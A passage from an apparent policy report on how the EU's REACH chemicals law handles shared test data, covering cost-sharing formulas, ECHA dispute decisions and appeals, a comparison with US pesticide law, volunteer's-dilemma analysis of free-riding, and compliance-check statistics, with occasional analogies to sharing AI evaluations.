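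ECHA now allows an extra charge for latecomers only if earlier registrants can show a legitimate reason for it, such as inflation. This protects small companies, many of which registered last because the law let them. It also means that a company loses little by letting others pay first, and it may get the data free after 12 years.

### Bands or sales volumes

Tonnage bands are broad, so a company that makes 1,000 tonnes a year pays the same as one that makes 100,000. Within the lower bands, volumes can differ tenfold. Some companies therefore argue for a split by actual production or sales. ECHA permits this and accepts that it may be fairer when volumes differ greatly.

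The European Commission study compared three models that companies had used in 2010 and 2013 by applying them to an imaginary SIEF with five members, whose annual volumes ranged from 2 to 2,000 tonnes. The bill was €200,000, of which €110,000 was for administration and €90,000 for technical work. The last column of the table splits the same bill strictly by volume, a calculation the consultants did not make.

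| Annual volume | Administration equal, studies by need | 5% of the bill equal, the rest by band | Administration equal, technical costs by band | Everything by exact volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tonnes | €37,903 | €92,003 | €64,640 | €124,146 |
| 1,000 tonnes | €37,903 | €92,003 | €64,640 | €62,073 |
| 200 tonnes | €33,353 | €11,006 | €26,266 | €12,415 |
| 20 tonnes | €30,320 | €2,893 | €22,423 | €1,241 |
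| 2 tonnes | €22,520 | €2,095 | €22,032 | €124 |

The consultants left the €38,000 cost of preparing the dossier out of the study-by-need column, so its figures are too low. They also gave the smallest company's total in that column as €29,020, but the parts add up to €22,520, which matches their figure per kilogram.

When companies split administrative costs equally, the smallest one pays about €11 per kilogram and the largest two or three cents. When they divide nearly all costs by tonnage band, the smallest pays €1.05 and the largest five cents. The consultants concluded that some of the rules companies had set in 2010 were unfair and discriminatory, and that equal shares of administrative costs were a main cause.

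Their measure was cost per kilogram, which is not the only reasonable one. All five companies need the basic studies, and an equal share of those would cost the 2-tonne company €520. Under the split based almost entirely on tonnage band, it pays €45 for all the technical work, and its larger competitors cover the rest. One can defend this as help for small companies, but the 2-tonne company pays much less than it would under a rule that each company pays for the data it uses.

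For a small company, how the group divides administrative costs matters far more than the choice between bands and exact volumes. In the example, switching from equal administrative shares to bands saves the 2-tonne company about €20,000. Switching again to exact volumes saves it less than €2,000 more. The 200-tonne company would pay slightly more by volume than by band.

Exact volumes also create a problem under competition law. Registrants may not tell each other their sales or production figures, so they would need a trustee, an independent third party that collects the figures and calculates the shares. A trustee can't protect the figures when only two companies split a bill by volume, because each can work out the other's volume from the total, its own share and its own volume. ECHA warns of a similar risk if companies divide the bands too finely.

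The 2016 regulation still divides costs mainly by tonnage band, but the rule that companies pay only for the information they must submit now covers administrative costs too. In 2014 the Directors' Contact Group accepted equal shares for general administrative costs that were not linked to a particular study, provided they were reasonable. ECHA's current guidance asks companies to divide these costs in proportion to the information each must submit. A newcomer can challenge an agreement that splits them equally regardless of tonnage, and the earlier registrants must then justify the split or may have to change it. AI models have no annual tonnage, so an AI version of the formula would need a different measure of size.

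Corporate groups had a further advantage. Under a model agreement from Cefic, the European chemical industry association, a group with several subsidiaries paid only once, at the rate of its largest registration. In one SIEF that the European Commission study examined, 99 registrants belonged to 68 enterprises. When the consultants treated the 1,000-, 200- and 20-tonne companies in their example as one group, the independent 2-tonne company's bill rose from €2,095 to €3,428, even under the cost-sharing model that gave it the lowest bill. ECHA now expects each subsidiary that is a separate legal entity to meet its own cost-sharing obligations.

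### What companies actually paid

The figures in all these examples are invented. In the European Commission study, companies reported what it had actually cost them to register a substance for the 2013 deadline. Each reported figure is one company's cost for one substance, and it includes official fees, dossier preparation, safety data sheets and other work, not just the price of a letter of access.

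| Tonnes a year | Companies | Median | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 | 43 | €63,886 | €81,364 | €21,070 to €428,571 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 86 | €50,000 | €76,848 | €5,435 to €555,556 |
| 10 to 100 | 24 | €45,000 | €69,676 | €2,000 to €330,000 |
| 1 to 10 | 19 | €20,000 | €34,794 | €543 to €150,000 |

In ECHA's invented dossier, a letter of access for the highest band costs about 24 times as much as one for the lowest. In the survey, the median cost of a whole registration in the highest band was only about three times that in the lowest. The gap is probably smaller partly because some expenses, such as staff time and safety data sheets, do not fall in proportion to volume. The survey answers also cover different substances with different numbers of registrants, and only 19 answers were for the lowest band.

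The study's cost breakdown for a typical substance between 100 and 1,000 tonnes gives a closer estimate of the price of shared data. Companies spent an average of 19% of the total on tests, letters of access and proposals for animal tests. The consultants estimated this at about €14,700 per company on average, with a median of about €9,600. A letter of access could cost more than that because it often also covered part of the dossier and administration.

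Another 12%, or about €9,300, went on joint registration and running the SIEF. Companies spent about 63 cents on organising the sharing for every euro they spent on data. The Commission's original impact assessment predated the SIEFs and did not include the full cost of setting them up. The Commission had expected testing and information to cost about €135,000 per substance in this band, but the consultants' estimate was about €34,000. Dossier work and coordination came to about €83,000 instead of the expected €38,000. Part of the saving on tests may not be real, since some companies had submitted dossiers without all the required data.

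The survey does not clearly show whether small companies paid more. In the highest tonnage band, the median cost was €80,000 for small and medium-sized companies and €61,943 for large ones, but in the 10-to-100-tonne band the small companies' median was slightly lower. The consultants concluded only that small companies' costs might be a little higher.

The same bill is nonetheless harder for a small company to pay. The consultants estimated that registration added about 5% to the price of a bulk chemical that sells at €1,000 a tonne, and less at higher volumes. A company that sells a few tonnes has far less revenue to cover the cost. Among companies that gave their main reason for withdrawing a substance, 47.5% of small and medium-sized ones named the cost of registration, compared with 34.7% of large ones.

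## Who gets access to the data, and what happens when firms refuse

Companies usually pay only for a letter of access, which does not include the laboratory's full reports. A company that later wants to register the substance outside the EU may have to buy further rights.

A company can often pay more to get a copy of the full report and the right to use it, or to become a co-owner. With a copy, it can check how the laboratory dosed the animals and answer ECHA's questions about the result. A co-owner can generally also use the study for other purposes and charge others for access, within limits agreed with the other owners.

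Every registrant is responsible for its own dossier, even if a lead registrant prepared most of it. ECHA expects each company to ensure that the data it submits are relevant and reliable, but a company with only a letter of access has to take much of this on trust.

### How a dispute proceeds

Suppose an importer wants to register 150 tonnes a year of a solvent and needs a 90-day rodent study that another company submitted six years ago. After the importer inquires, ECHA sends it the earlier registrant's name and address. Article 27, *Sharing of existing data in the case of registered substances* (2018), sets out the next steps.

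The importer must ask for the rodent study, because it involved vertebrate animals. It may also ask for other data, such as a melting point, but could measure that itself. Both companies must then make every effort to agree on access and on a fair price. They can instead submit the matter to an arbitration board and accept its order.

If the talks fail, the importer can complain to ECHA, though not until a month after it received the contact details. It must tell the earlier registrant that it is complaining. It uploads the two companies' correspondence through ECHA's online form, *Submit a dispute claim*, to show how it tried to reach an agreement. According to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, ECHA wants companies to complain only as a last resort.

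ECHA then asks the earlier registrant for its own record of the talks. If none arrives by the deadline, ECHA decides on the importer's evidence alone, so the earlier registrant cannot stop the procedure by ignoring it. According to ECHA's *Settling disputes arising from the failure to reach an agreement* (2021), two staff members without conflicts of interest handle each case. ECHA has one month to decide, not counting time spent waiting for the earlier registrant's evidence.

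If ECHA decides in the importer's favour, it grants permission to refer to the study. The importer then has two months to prove that it has paid the owner a share of the cost, and it may not use the permission until ECHA has acknowledged the proof. If the importer sends no proof, ECHA revokes the permission.

ECHA does not settle the final price. An owner that thinks the payment is too low can claim a proportionate share of the study's cost. If it also gives the importer the full study report, it can claim an equal share in a national court. If the study cost €100,000 and the importer is the fifth company to use it, an equal share is €20,000. If the importer has paid only €12,000, the owner would have to sue for the other €8,000.

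Either company can appeal to ECHA's Board of Appeal within three months, for a fee. The two can also keep negotiating, which ECHA (2021) strongly encouraged in one decision even after granting permission. A company normally waits three weeks after submitting a registration before it starts production or import. The earlier registrant can also slow a newcomer down by having this period extended by four months.

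Disputes that began in the SIEFs followed a similar procedure under Article 30.

### How an owner can keep a rival out

Data owners can abuse the rules too. A newcomer is not allowed to repeat an animal study, so until the 12 years are up, its only source for the data may be the rival that owns the study.

Fasey and Bolzonello (2019), in *Administrative Precedent and the Application of the REACH Regulation*, warn that an owner could use this position to shut out, delay or overcharge a competitor. Fasey was then a member of the Board of Appeal, and Bolzonello was one of its legal advisers. Fasey and Bolzonello (2020) give examples of overcharging, including inflated study valuations, unjustified administrative costs and double-counted costs.

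A case from Italy shows what can happen without a procedure like ECHA's. The EU's pesticide rules banned duplicate animal tests and required companies to share the results, but no authority could grant access when negotiations failed. Bayer CropScience held a study that a competitor needed to enter the market. In 2011 the Italian competition authority fined Bayer for its conduct in the negotiations, and the fine was upheld on appeal.

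From 21 June 2016, lead registrants could also obstruct newcomers by withholding a token, because ECHA's online system would not accept a registration for an already registered substance without one. The requirement stopped newcomers from avoiding payment by filing alone, but it also let a lead registrant block a company that needed none of its data. In 2018 the Board of Appeal found no legal basis for this power. ECHA now issues the token itself if a company asks to submit all its information separately.

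### The vanadium case

The first appeal over data sharing concerned the price of registering late. In January 2013 FW Hempel Metallurgical wanted to register a vanadium substance in the 100-to-1,000-tonne band, and a consortium quoted it €54,166.67 for a letter of access. This consisted of a €44,000 base fee, €1,000 for administration, and €9,166.67 for buying after 2010, which the consortium charged at 10% a year for 25 months.

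Hempel objected to both additions and complained to ECHA before the 2013 deadline. ECHA let Hempel proceed with its registration without the full data while the dispute continued, and in July 2013 gave it permission to refer to the consortium's animal studies. The consortium appealed both decisions, and the Board of Appeal dismissed the appeals in December 2014, according to K&L Gates, the law firm that represented Hempel.

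The consortium argued that ECHA should have assessed only how hard each side had negotiated, not the terms themselves. The Board answered that the effort and the terms were connected, because the effort REACH demands of both sides is an effort to reach cost-sharing terms that are fair, transparent and non-discriminatory. A charge that only later buyers pay is discriminatory unless the sellers have a legitimate reason for it.

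The consortium also said it would even out the costs among all registrants later. But during the talks it had not told Hempel that the surcharge and the administrative fee would be part of that calculation. It had also presented the lower price as a reward for buying early, which was hard to reconcile with refunding the difference.

The consortium pointed out that it had sent round a draft agreement in 2010. The Board replied that the duty to negotiate begins when a company asks for data, so Hempel did not have to start negotiating three years before its deadline. According to ECHA, the European Commission drew on the Board's cost-sharing decisions when it drafted its 2016 regulation.

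In 2019, ECHA's Board of Appeal considered an annual surcharge of 8% in a data-sharing dispute over a dye called Acid Orange 7. Bergeson & Campbell's *BoA Issues Landmark Decision In Data Sharing Dispute* reports that the Board confirmed that ECHA may judge whether the terms themselves are fair. Fasey and Bolzonello read the ruling to mean that neither an annual surcharge nor a risk premium is an actual cost, so a data owner may not charge either. ECHA's 2022 guidance still allows a justified premium.

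### When both sides negotiate badly

When talks failed, ECHA assessed the negotiations before deciding whether to grant permission, although the text of REACH might suggest that it must always do so. ECHA (2017) explained that this assessment was meant to protect the interests of both sides. A newcomer had to show that it had negotiated constructively and tried every way to reach an agreement.

This approach did not work for Tecnofluid, an Italian company that wanted to register eight substances. A consortium managed the data for these and 43 related substances. Tecnofluid asked for an itemised list of data and costs in at least a dozen emails in 2016 and 2017. The lead registrants sent a list of key studies with one combined cost for each property, so Tecnofluid could not check what any single study had cost. The lead registrants also proposed that companies affiliated with an existing registrant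 should pay nothing.

Tecnofluid applied to ECHA in December 2017. On 25 May 2018, six days before the last registration deadline, ECHA refused all eight applications. It agreed that the lead registrants had not been transparent and had failed to justify the exemption for affiliates. But it gave more weight to its conclusion that Tecnofluid had shown no "real intention to find an agreement".

The *Decision of the Board of Appeal of the European Chemicals Agency* (2020) overturned ECHA's refusals to grant permission to use the owner's data. It held that ECHA must grant permission if the owner insists on unclear, unfair or discriminatory terms despite the newcomer's objections, whatever ECHA thinks of the newcomer's motives. The Board reasoned that owners could otherwise draw out the talks, and that a company shut out of the market would have an incentive to accept bad terms.

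The lead registrants defended the exemption by saying it would also cover any Tecnofluid affiliates and reduce paperwork. The Board replied that registrants share the cost of paperwork anyway. More than two years after the deadline, it ordered ECHA to grant the permissions. Even a successful appeal can come too late for a company that cannot legally sell the substance in the meantime.

Applicants can also lose on appeal. Dow Benelux wanted access to studies on the biocide THPS under the EU's biocides law, which has a similar procedure. According to ECHA's Board of Appeal, Dow and the data owner had agreed to have a consultant compare their products, and to stop negotiating if the consultant could not establish chemical similarity. The comparison was inconclusive.

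ECHA nevertheless granted Dow permission. The Board annulled that decision, and in May 2019 ECHA granted permission again, arguing that a contract could not override the duty to share. The owner appealed a second time and won in November 2020. According to Fieldfisher, the owner's law firm, the Board found that ECHA should have heard the owner before deciding again.

### How often companies complained, and who won

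ECHA's published lists contain 131 decisions on REACH data-sharing disputes from October 2010 to January 2024. Applicants won 88 of them and lost 41, and ECHA declared two inadmissible.

| Period | Decisions | For the applicant | Against | Inadmissible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2013 | 23 | 8 | 13 | 2 |
| 2014–2016 | 16 | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| 2017–2018 | 59 | 43 | 16 | 0 |
| 2019–January 2024 | 33 | 28 | 5 | 0 |

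The lists leave out the eight refusals that Tecnofluid had overturned, so the totals are slightly too low.

Formal disputes were rare. By the end of 2018 ECHA had listed 98 decisions on them, about one for every 900 registrations. This is weak evidence that companies were content with their terms, because a company that needed to register quickly might pay an unfair price instead of waiting for ECHA.

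Up to 2013, ECHA decided most cases against the applicant. Applicants did much better after the 2016 regulation, perhaps because it specified what they could ask for, such as an itemised bill. In 7 of the 16 refusals in 2017 and 2018, ECHA's keywords indicate that the applicant had complained too soon, either without exhausting all efforts or without treating the complaint as a last resort. ECHA raised the same objection in a refusal in October 2021, although that dispute was also about itemised costs.

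A decision in the applicant's favour did not always lead to access. According to its latest list, ECHA closed 14 of the 28 favourable decisions since 2019 without giving final permission, because the applicant sent no proof of payment or the dispute was over for another reason. Some of these companies may have settled with the data owner, and others may have been unwilling to pay.

### What small companies and data owners say

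ECHA's decisions suggest that small companies were often right to complain about prices and missing cost breakdowns. In two cases in July 2013, ECHA ruled in favor of applicants where the price did not depend on the tonnage band. It did the same in April 2016, where all registrants paid equal administrative costs regardless of tonnage.

Delay was another common problem. Of the 43 decisions that applicants won in 2017 and 2018, 22 have keywords about late or missing replies. A data owner that takes months to quote a price can keep a competitor off the market without refusing to share. Tecnofluid also complained about delay at ECHA, saying the agency had suspended the company's case for about three months while ECHA's ambassador for small and medium-sized enterprises intervened.

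Data owners reply that newcomers can exploit the procedure too. An owner has already paid for the study and may have to go to court to recover a fair share. If ECHA granted permission automatically, a newcomer would have little reason to negotiate seriously. Fasey and Bolzonello accept this as a reason to attach conditions to permission, but they called the problem hypothetical. In late 2020 they knew of no owner that had brought such a claim in a national court. Owners might also have held back because the sums were too small to be worth a lawsuit, possibly in another country.

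### What competitors may not tell each other

Article 25 bars registrants from exchanging information about their production capacity, production volumes, import volumes, sales volumes and market shares. EU competition law also prohibits agreements that restrict competition and bars dominant companies from abusing their position, for instance by charging excessive prices for data.

Registrants still need to know something about each other's volumes to divide the work and its cost. ECHA advises them to use tonnage bands instead of individual figures where they can. A company that reports only that it falls in the band of 100 to 1,000 tonnes a year reveals little about its actual sales. If the work requires exact figures, for instance to estimate total emissions, each company can send its figure to a trustee, who tells the group only the total.

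A company can also keep sensitive information out of the joint part of the registration. It can write its own chemical safety report, which may be useful if the joint report would reveal how its customers use the substance. Article 11 lets it submit other information separately if sharing that information would cause it substantial commercial harm, though it must explain why.

A company that does not want competitors to know it is interested in a substance can appoint a third-party representative, who negotiates in its place while the company remains legally responsible for the registration. When it registers, the company can also ask ECHA not to publish certain details online, but it must give reasons.

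These safeguards work fairly well for toxicity studies because registrants can separate most of the scientific content from their business information. For example, a report on liver damage in rats does not include the solvent's buyers or price.

### How US pesticide law handles the same problem

US pesticide law makes it easier for a newcomer to enter the market before agreeing on a price for the data. Under the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act, a later applicant can rely on another company's data without that company's consent if it offers to pay and submits evidence of the offer to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). If the companies cannot agree within 90 days, either can start binding arbitration. The EPA does not delay the registration while the arbitrators set the payment.

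An owner that refuses to take part in the arbitration loses its right to compensation, and an applicant that refuses loses its registration or never gets one.

The owner of data on a new active ingredient has exclusive use for 10 years from the ingredient's first registration, and the EPA can extend this by up to three years for certain minor uses. During that time, a competitor needs the owner's permission to use the data. The right to compensation lasts 15 years from the date the owner submitted the study. REACH has no period of exclusive use, and its right to compensation ends after 12 years.

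The chemical company Monsanto challenged the US system in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1984. The court held that safety data were property if state law protected them as trade secrets, so the Constitution required just compensation if the government took them. Whether the government had taken Monsanto's data depended largely on what the law guaranteed when the company submitted them.

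From October 1972 to September 1978, the law guaranteed that trade secrets would stay confidential and barred the EPA from using them for another applicant without the owner's permission. Using those data for a competitor could therefore be a taking, though Monsanto first had to seek payment through arbitration and could then claim any shortfall from the government. Using data submitted after the 1978 amendments was not a taking, because companies knew the new terms and accepted them in return for a registration. The court also found no taking for data from before October 1972, because the law then offered no such guarantee. A US law that made AI developers hand over evaluations they had already built in private would probably raise the same constitutional question.

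The US statute does not specify how arbitrators should calculate compensation, so neither side can be sure of the price when the newcomer starts selling. REACH has detailed rules on price, but a newcomer that needs another company's animal study cannot enter the market until it reaches an agreement or persuades ECHA to grant access.

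## Free-riding under REACH and the quality of the shared data

The access rules protect newcomers from data owners that overcharge or stall. Companies that pay for testing also need protection, because their competitors often prefer to wait for someone else to pay for it. Economists and sociologists usually study this problem with a simple game.

### The volunteer's dilemma

*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) describes a group in which one member's effort is enough to benefit everyone. Suppose *n* companies need the same study. Each gains *b* if at least one of them commissions it, and any company that commissions it pays *c*, which is less than *b*. Each decides without knowing what the others will do. Each company would rather pay for the study than go without it, but would most like another company to pay.

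For each of the *n* companies, this game has an equilibrium in which only that company tests and the others rely on it. Diekmann (1993) points out that players usually can't reach any of these equilibria without coordination, because nothing in the game determines which company should volunteer. That leaves the symmetric equilibrium, in which every company tests with the same probability.

Let *q* be the chance that a company does not test. If it tests, it gets *b* − *c* for certain. If it waits, it gets *b* unless all the others wait too, so on average it gets *b*(1 − *q*^(*n* − 1)). A company is willing to leave its choice to chance only if the two amounts are equal, so *q*^(*n* − 1) = *c*/*b*. The chance that all *n* companies wait is therefore (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n* − 1)).

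The table applies the formula to a study that costs €20,000 and is worth €100,000 to each company.

| Companies | Chance that a given company tests | Chance that nobody tests | Chance that two or more test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% | 64% |
| 3 | 55% | 9% | 58% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% | 53% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% | 51% |
| 100 | 2% | 20% | 48% |

As the group grows, each company becomes less likely to test, and this outweighs the larger number of possible volunteers, so it becomes more likely that nobody tests. *Let George Do It* gives a general version of this result. Yet even among a hundred companies, two or more pay for the same study almost half the time.

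Each company gains €80,000 on average, the same as if it always paid for the study itself, so it does not benefit from having 99 competitors that need the same data. If the hundred companies commissioned one study and split the bill, each would gain €99,800.

A ban on duplicate tests would not solve the free-rider problem. In *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma*, Bergstrom (2012) changed the game so that only one volunteer has to act, and found that larger groups were still more likely to have no volunteers.

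The prediction about group size has not held up well in experiments, and real companies can talk before they decide. The model is more useful for showing which payoffs a law has to change.

### How REACH changes the payoffs

In Diekmann's game, a company that waits gets the full benefit for free as soon as someone else tests. Under REACH, that company has to pay its share before it can register, and the company that commissioned the study gets most of its money back. If a hundred companies split the €20,000 equally, each pays €200, whether it led the work or joined later.

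The leader still bears some costs that the others don't fully repay, such as staff time, money tied up for years and the risk that few companies join. Suppose these come to €2,000. The companies still face a volunteer's dilemma, but leading now costs €2,000 instead of €20,000, and the chance that none of the hundred takes the lead falls from about 20% to about 2%.

A group is much more likely to have no leader when its substance earns little. If a registration is worth only €5,000 to each of four companies after they have paid for the data, the same €2,000 burden gives a 29% chance that nobody leads. This fits the worry before the 2018 deadline that some groups of small-volume companies would have no active member.

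REACH also provides some of the coordination that Diekmann's players lack. Companies receive each other's contact details and have to agree on a lead registrant. If ECHA has demanded a study and the companies cannot agree on who will do it, ECHA can name one of them. Companies can still benefit from each other's work in several ways without paying a full share.

### Waiting for others to register

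*Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Weesie, 1994) studies the case where players can see each other's behaviour. Each player decides how long to wait in the hope that another will go first, and everyone is worse off while nobody acts.

During the phase-in period, a pre-registered company had almost no such cost until its own deadline, and when it finally paid, it normally owed earlier registrants no interest. Companies reported a reluctance to lead before 2018, as one would expect under these terms. But small companies that waited for the last deadline were not evading a duty.

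Waiting to register has been more expensive since 2018 for a company that is not yet on the market, because it earns nothing from the substance in the EU until it registers. Earlier registrants can raise that cost by asking for a four-month extension of the newcomer's waiting period. According to ECHA, this applies when the companies have agreed to share information submitted less than 12 years ago, and the agency has no discretion over the request. A newcomer that would earn €5,000 a month from the substance loses €20,000. The extension therefore discourages late arrival, but none of that money goes to the companies that paid for the tests.

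### Waiting for the data to become free

The 12-year rule gives companies another reason to wait. ECHA explains that the 12 years start when a company submits the study summary, not when the laboratory does the test. If a company submitted a study from 1985 in 2010, others could use the summary without compensation from 2022. If nobody has submitted the study yet, its owner can still charge for it, however old it is.

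Summaries that companies submitted for the first registration deadline became free for other registrants to use by the end of November 2022, and those for the second by the end of May 2025. Summaries first submitted for the last deadline will become free by the end of May 2030. Companies often add data later, so a single dossier can contain studies with different submission dates. ECHA's reply to an inquiry tells a newcomer which summaries are already free.

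The rule can't have led many companies to wait while the forums existed. Registration under REACH began in June 2008, so the first summaries that companies submitted under it became free in June 2020, two years after the last deadline for pre-registered substances. A company already selling one of these substances would have had to stop selling it until its competitors' REACH data became free.

Suppose access to the data costs *P*, a company would earn a profit of *r* a year from the substance, and the data will be free in *T* years. Ignoring interest, the company does better to wait if *rT* is less than *P*. If access costs €50,000 and 12 years remain, only a company that expects to earn less than about €4,200 a year should wait. With two years left, any company that expects to earn less than €25,000 a year should wait. The rule therefore gives few companies a reason to wait at first, but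 many more near the end of the period.

Infraserv, a company that helps with registration, advertises the rule as a way to make registrations easier and cheaper, but warns customers that the free data may not be sufficient. The advertisement suggests some demand for free data, but doesn't show how many companies have delayed a registration to get it.

After 12 years, a newcomer may still have to share administrative costs, and it remains responsible for the quality of what it submits. ECHA warns that some old summaries do not meet current requirements and advises newcomers to make sure the full study report is available.

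The 12-year rule also covers read-across, in which a company uses data on one substance to predict the properties of a similar one. A study can therefore become free for companies that register a different chemical. Until then, they have to negotiate with the study's owner case by case, and REACH's data-sharing procedure does not help them. The end of the 12 years therefore matters more to them than to registrants of the same substance, who can always ask ECHA to intervene.

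### Paying once and refusing to pay for updates

Article 22 of REACH requires companies to update a registration when they learn something new about the substance's hazards or uses, and ECHA may demand studies that the group left out. Companies that bought a letter of access years ago may see no reason to pay again for updates and new studies.

The best evidence on this comes from ECHA's *A study to gather insights on the drivers, barriers, costs and benefits* (2017), for which consultants at Amec Foster Wheeler surveyed registrants and interviewed some of them about updates. They found that members paid once for a letter of access, and that lead registrants often had no way to collect money from them for later work. Some members thought they were finished once they had a registration number. Many forums were at risk of breaking up after registration, which would leave nobody to organise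 an update.

Of the companies that responded, 68% had no system to help them monitor for new data. This has a similar effect to free-riding, though it isn't free-riding in the strict sense, since a company can't refuse to pay for an update that nobody has proposed. The cause is also similar, because an update benefits every registrant of the substance, as well as workers and the public, while the company that starts the work has to find the money and persuade the others.

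Respondents also blamed the law, because Article 22 required updates "without undue delay" but didn't make clear to them whether the lead registrant, the group or each company had to act. Many were busy with the 2018 deadline, and several small companies saw no benefit in REACH at all. Changes in a substance's official hazard classification did prompt updates, probably because they affect the labels and safety information that customers see. Some trade associations and consortia had also made updates part of their regular work on product safety.

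The consultants recommended a compulsory review at fixed intervals, such as every three years, in which a company with nothing to change would confirm that its data were still correct. The European Commission instead adopted a regulation in 2020 that sets deadlines for updates, after member states and ECHA had raised concerns in 2017 and 2018 about late updates, as Cefic's *Guide for compliance with EU REACH Article 22(1) deadlines* (2025) recounts. The deadlines set when a company must act on new information, but they give it no extra reason to look for any.

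The 2016 regulation on data sharing requires companies to agree in advance how they will split the cost of a substance evaluation, in which a member state investigates a particular concern about a chemical. They must also consider other demands that ECHA might make later. Because they can't know the amount in advance, ECHA recommends that they agree on a formula. Under the formula, a company may pay more if it contributes more to the concern, for example because its customers use the substance in a way that exposes more people. A company that has stopped making the substance may still have to pay its share of an evaluation.

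If a company refuses to pay for a study that ECHA has demanded, the company that carried out the test can sue it for an equal share of the cost. The companies that paid can also deny it the use of the study. Normally the lead registrant submits a new study for the whole group, which brings every member into compliance, including any that didn't pay. Under ECHA's guidance, the paying members can prevent this by each submitting the study individually.

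Suppose ten companies have to supply a study that costs €300,000, and one refuses to pay its €30,000 share. The other nine pay €33,333 each and file the result in their own parts of the registration, leaving the joint part unchanged. The nine have then met ECHA's demand, but national authorities can take action against the tenth, which has not.

This remedy restores exclusion, which the rest of the system depends on. It is clumsy because nine companies have to file what one could have filed for all, and cover the missing share unless they recover it in court. It also works only if the tenth company expects the authorities to act, and ECHA can't impose the penalty itself.

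In 2025 ECHA followed up its demands for information on 241 substances. About 70% of the companies had supplied what it asked for, and ECHA referred the remaining 30% of cases to member states for enforcement, according to CIRS Group's *ECHA Releases 2025 Annual Statistics on Chemical Evaluations* (2026). The 30% will include companies whose tests were late or whose scientific arguments ECHA rejected, so it does not show how many refused to pay.

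### Opting out with thin data

A company can stay in the joint submission but submit some or all of its data separately. It may have a good reason to opt out this way, such as having a better study of its own or disagreeing with the lead registrant over which data to use. But it can also opt out to avoid buying the shared studies, and instead submit an old summary or a weak argument that no test is needed.

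Such a dossier can get through registration. When a company registers, ECHA checks that the dossier is complete, but according to its guide to dossier evaluation, this check doesn't cover the quality or adequacy of the data. The agency examines those later, in a compliance check, and only for the dossiers it selects. The company can sell the substance in the meantime.

ECHA has up to 12 months to examine a selected dossier and draft a decision. Registrants then have 30 days to comment. ECHA generally takes another three to nine months to send the draft to the member states, which have 30 days to propose changes. If ECHA uses the full 12 months, it cannot adopt a decision for 17 to 23 months, or longer if member states disagree. The company gets time to do the test after that.

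REACH has several measures against companies that opt out of the joint submission with thin data. A company that opts out must tell ECHA and the earlier registrants that it is submitting data separately, and must share those data if another registrant asks. Separate submission is also one of the legal grounds on which ECHA gives a dossier priority for a compliance check. If the data are inadequate, ECHA sends the company its own decision. The company may then have to pay for the kind of data it tried to avoid, either by sharing the cost of an existing study from the joint dossier or by joining the other registrants in funding a new one.

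CIRS Group reports that in 2025 ECHA checked 13 dossiers from companies that had opted out, covering 11 substances, and found almost all of them non-compliant. This is the most direct evidence that companies use opt-outs to submit poor data, but the sample is very small and ECHA had singled out these dossiers for inspection. The result also doesn't show why the data were poor, since a company that sincerely preferred its own study could fail the check as easily as one that wanted to save money. It doesn't show how much worse the opt-outs were than joint dossiers either, because ECHA often finds fault with those too.

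Companies can also withdraw before ECHA's decision becomes final. If a company stops making or importing the substance after it receives the draft decision, its registration becomes invalid and ECHA drops it from the case. It would have to register again to return to the market, and might then have to contribute to the costs that the others had paid in the meantime. A company that no longer cares much about the substance can therefore sell it for years with sparse data and leave when it would have to pay for more.

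### Selling without a registration

The simplest way to avoid the cost is to import or make a substance and never register it. Exclusion from the market is supposed to prevent this, but it works only if someone detects the missing registration. National inspectors, not ECHA, check whether companies have the registrations they need.

Inspectors checking imported substances and products across the EU in 2024 found non-compliance for 7% of substances imported on their own and 32% of substances imported in mixtures, according to 3E's *Concerning REACH Violations*. Mixtures are harder to police than single substances because an importer must register each component that reaches one tonne a year, and may not know exactly what its supplier has put in the product.

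These figures come from goods that inspectors chose to examine, so they are not estimates for all chemicals on the European market. They suggest that exclusion works fairly well when inspectors can easily identify the substance and much less well when they can't. An unregistered importer damages the system more than a company that pays late, because it competes with companies that pay for testing while contributing nothing.

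### When the whole group tests too little

In all these cases, one company leaves a cost to others that need the same data. A group can also share its costs fairly and still produce poor data. If all its members contribute equally to a cheap dossier that lacks an expensive study, none of them is free-riding on the others, but workers, customers and the environment bear the risk of any hazard the study would have revealed.

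The cost-sharing rules can't stop a group from deciding that a 90-day study is unnecessary. Every member saves money by skipping it, so ECHA has no dispute to settle. A newcomer that wants a lower price has no reason to object either. Only a regulator, or a member worried about its own liability, has an interest in better data.

When ECHA finds that a study is missing, it usually just orders the group to supply it, so leaving the study out is a good bet. Suppose a study costs €100,000 and there is a 23.5% chance that ECHA will check the dossier and demand the study. The group's expected cost is €23,500 if it waits for the demand, compared with €100,000 if it tests at the start. Even if a check were certain, the group would only pay later what it should have paid earlier. The cost of dealing with ECHA and the threat of national penalties make waiting less attractive, but REACH has no automatic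 surcharge for omitting a study.

Sharing data also spreads mistakes. A flaw in a shared dossier affects every registration that relies on it, whereas if ten companies test separately, one company's results may expose flaws in the others' work. AI developers that adopted a single shared test would run a similar risk, because a dangerous capability that the test missed would go unnoticed at every company.

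REACH tries to counter this by making all registrants jointly responsible for the shared data. ECHA sends its decision to every member whose tonnage band requires the missing information, so a company can't blame the lead registrant. This gives members a reason to read as much of the dossier as their letter of access allows before they rely on it.

### What compliance checks have found

By the end of 2025, ECHA had checked 16,100 registrations, or 23.5% of all dossiers submitted, according to CIRS Group. Bergeson & Campbell's *ECHA Updates Annual Evaluation Statistics and Recommendations to Registrants on Improving Dossiers* (2025) reports a higher share for high-volume chemicals, with 34% of registrations for 100 tonnes or more a year checked by the end of 2024.

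The number of substances checked is less clear. Bergeson & Campbell report 3,200 by the end of 2024, while CIRS Group gives 2,380 for a year later. A cumulative total can't fall, so the two figures must count different things. The lower one may cover only high-volume substances, which CIRS Group discusses in the same passage.

REACH originally required ECHA to check at least 5% of the dossiers in each tonnage band, and the agency has done much more than that. Each check covers many registrations because ECHA examines a substance's dossiers together. In 2025 it carried out 214 checks on nearly 1,200 registrations for 196 substances, down from 313 checks on almost 2,000 registrations for 272 substances in 2024.

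In 2025, ECHA adopted 208 decisions after compliance checks, each requiring companies to supply missing information. Most of them probably resulted from checks in 2024, because a decision takes many months. If so, about two in three of that year's 313 checks led ECHA to demand more data. This failure rate is a rough estimate, since some decisions will have come from checks in other years and one check may lead to more than one decision.

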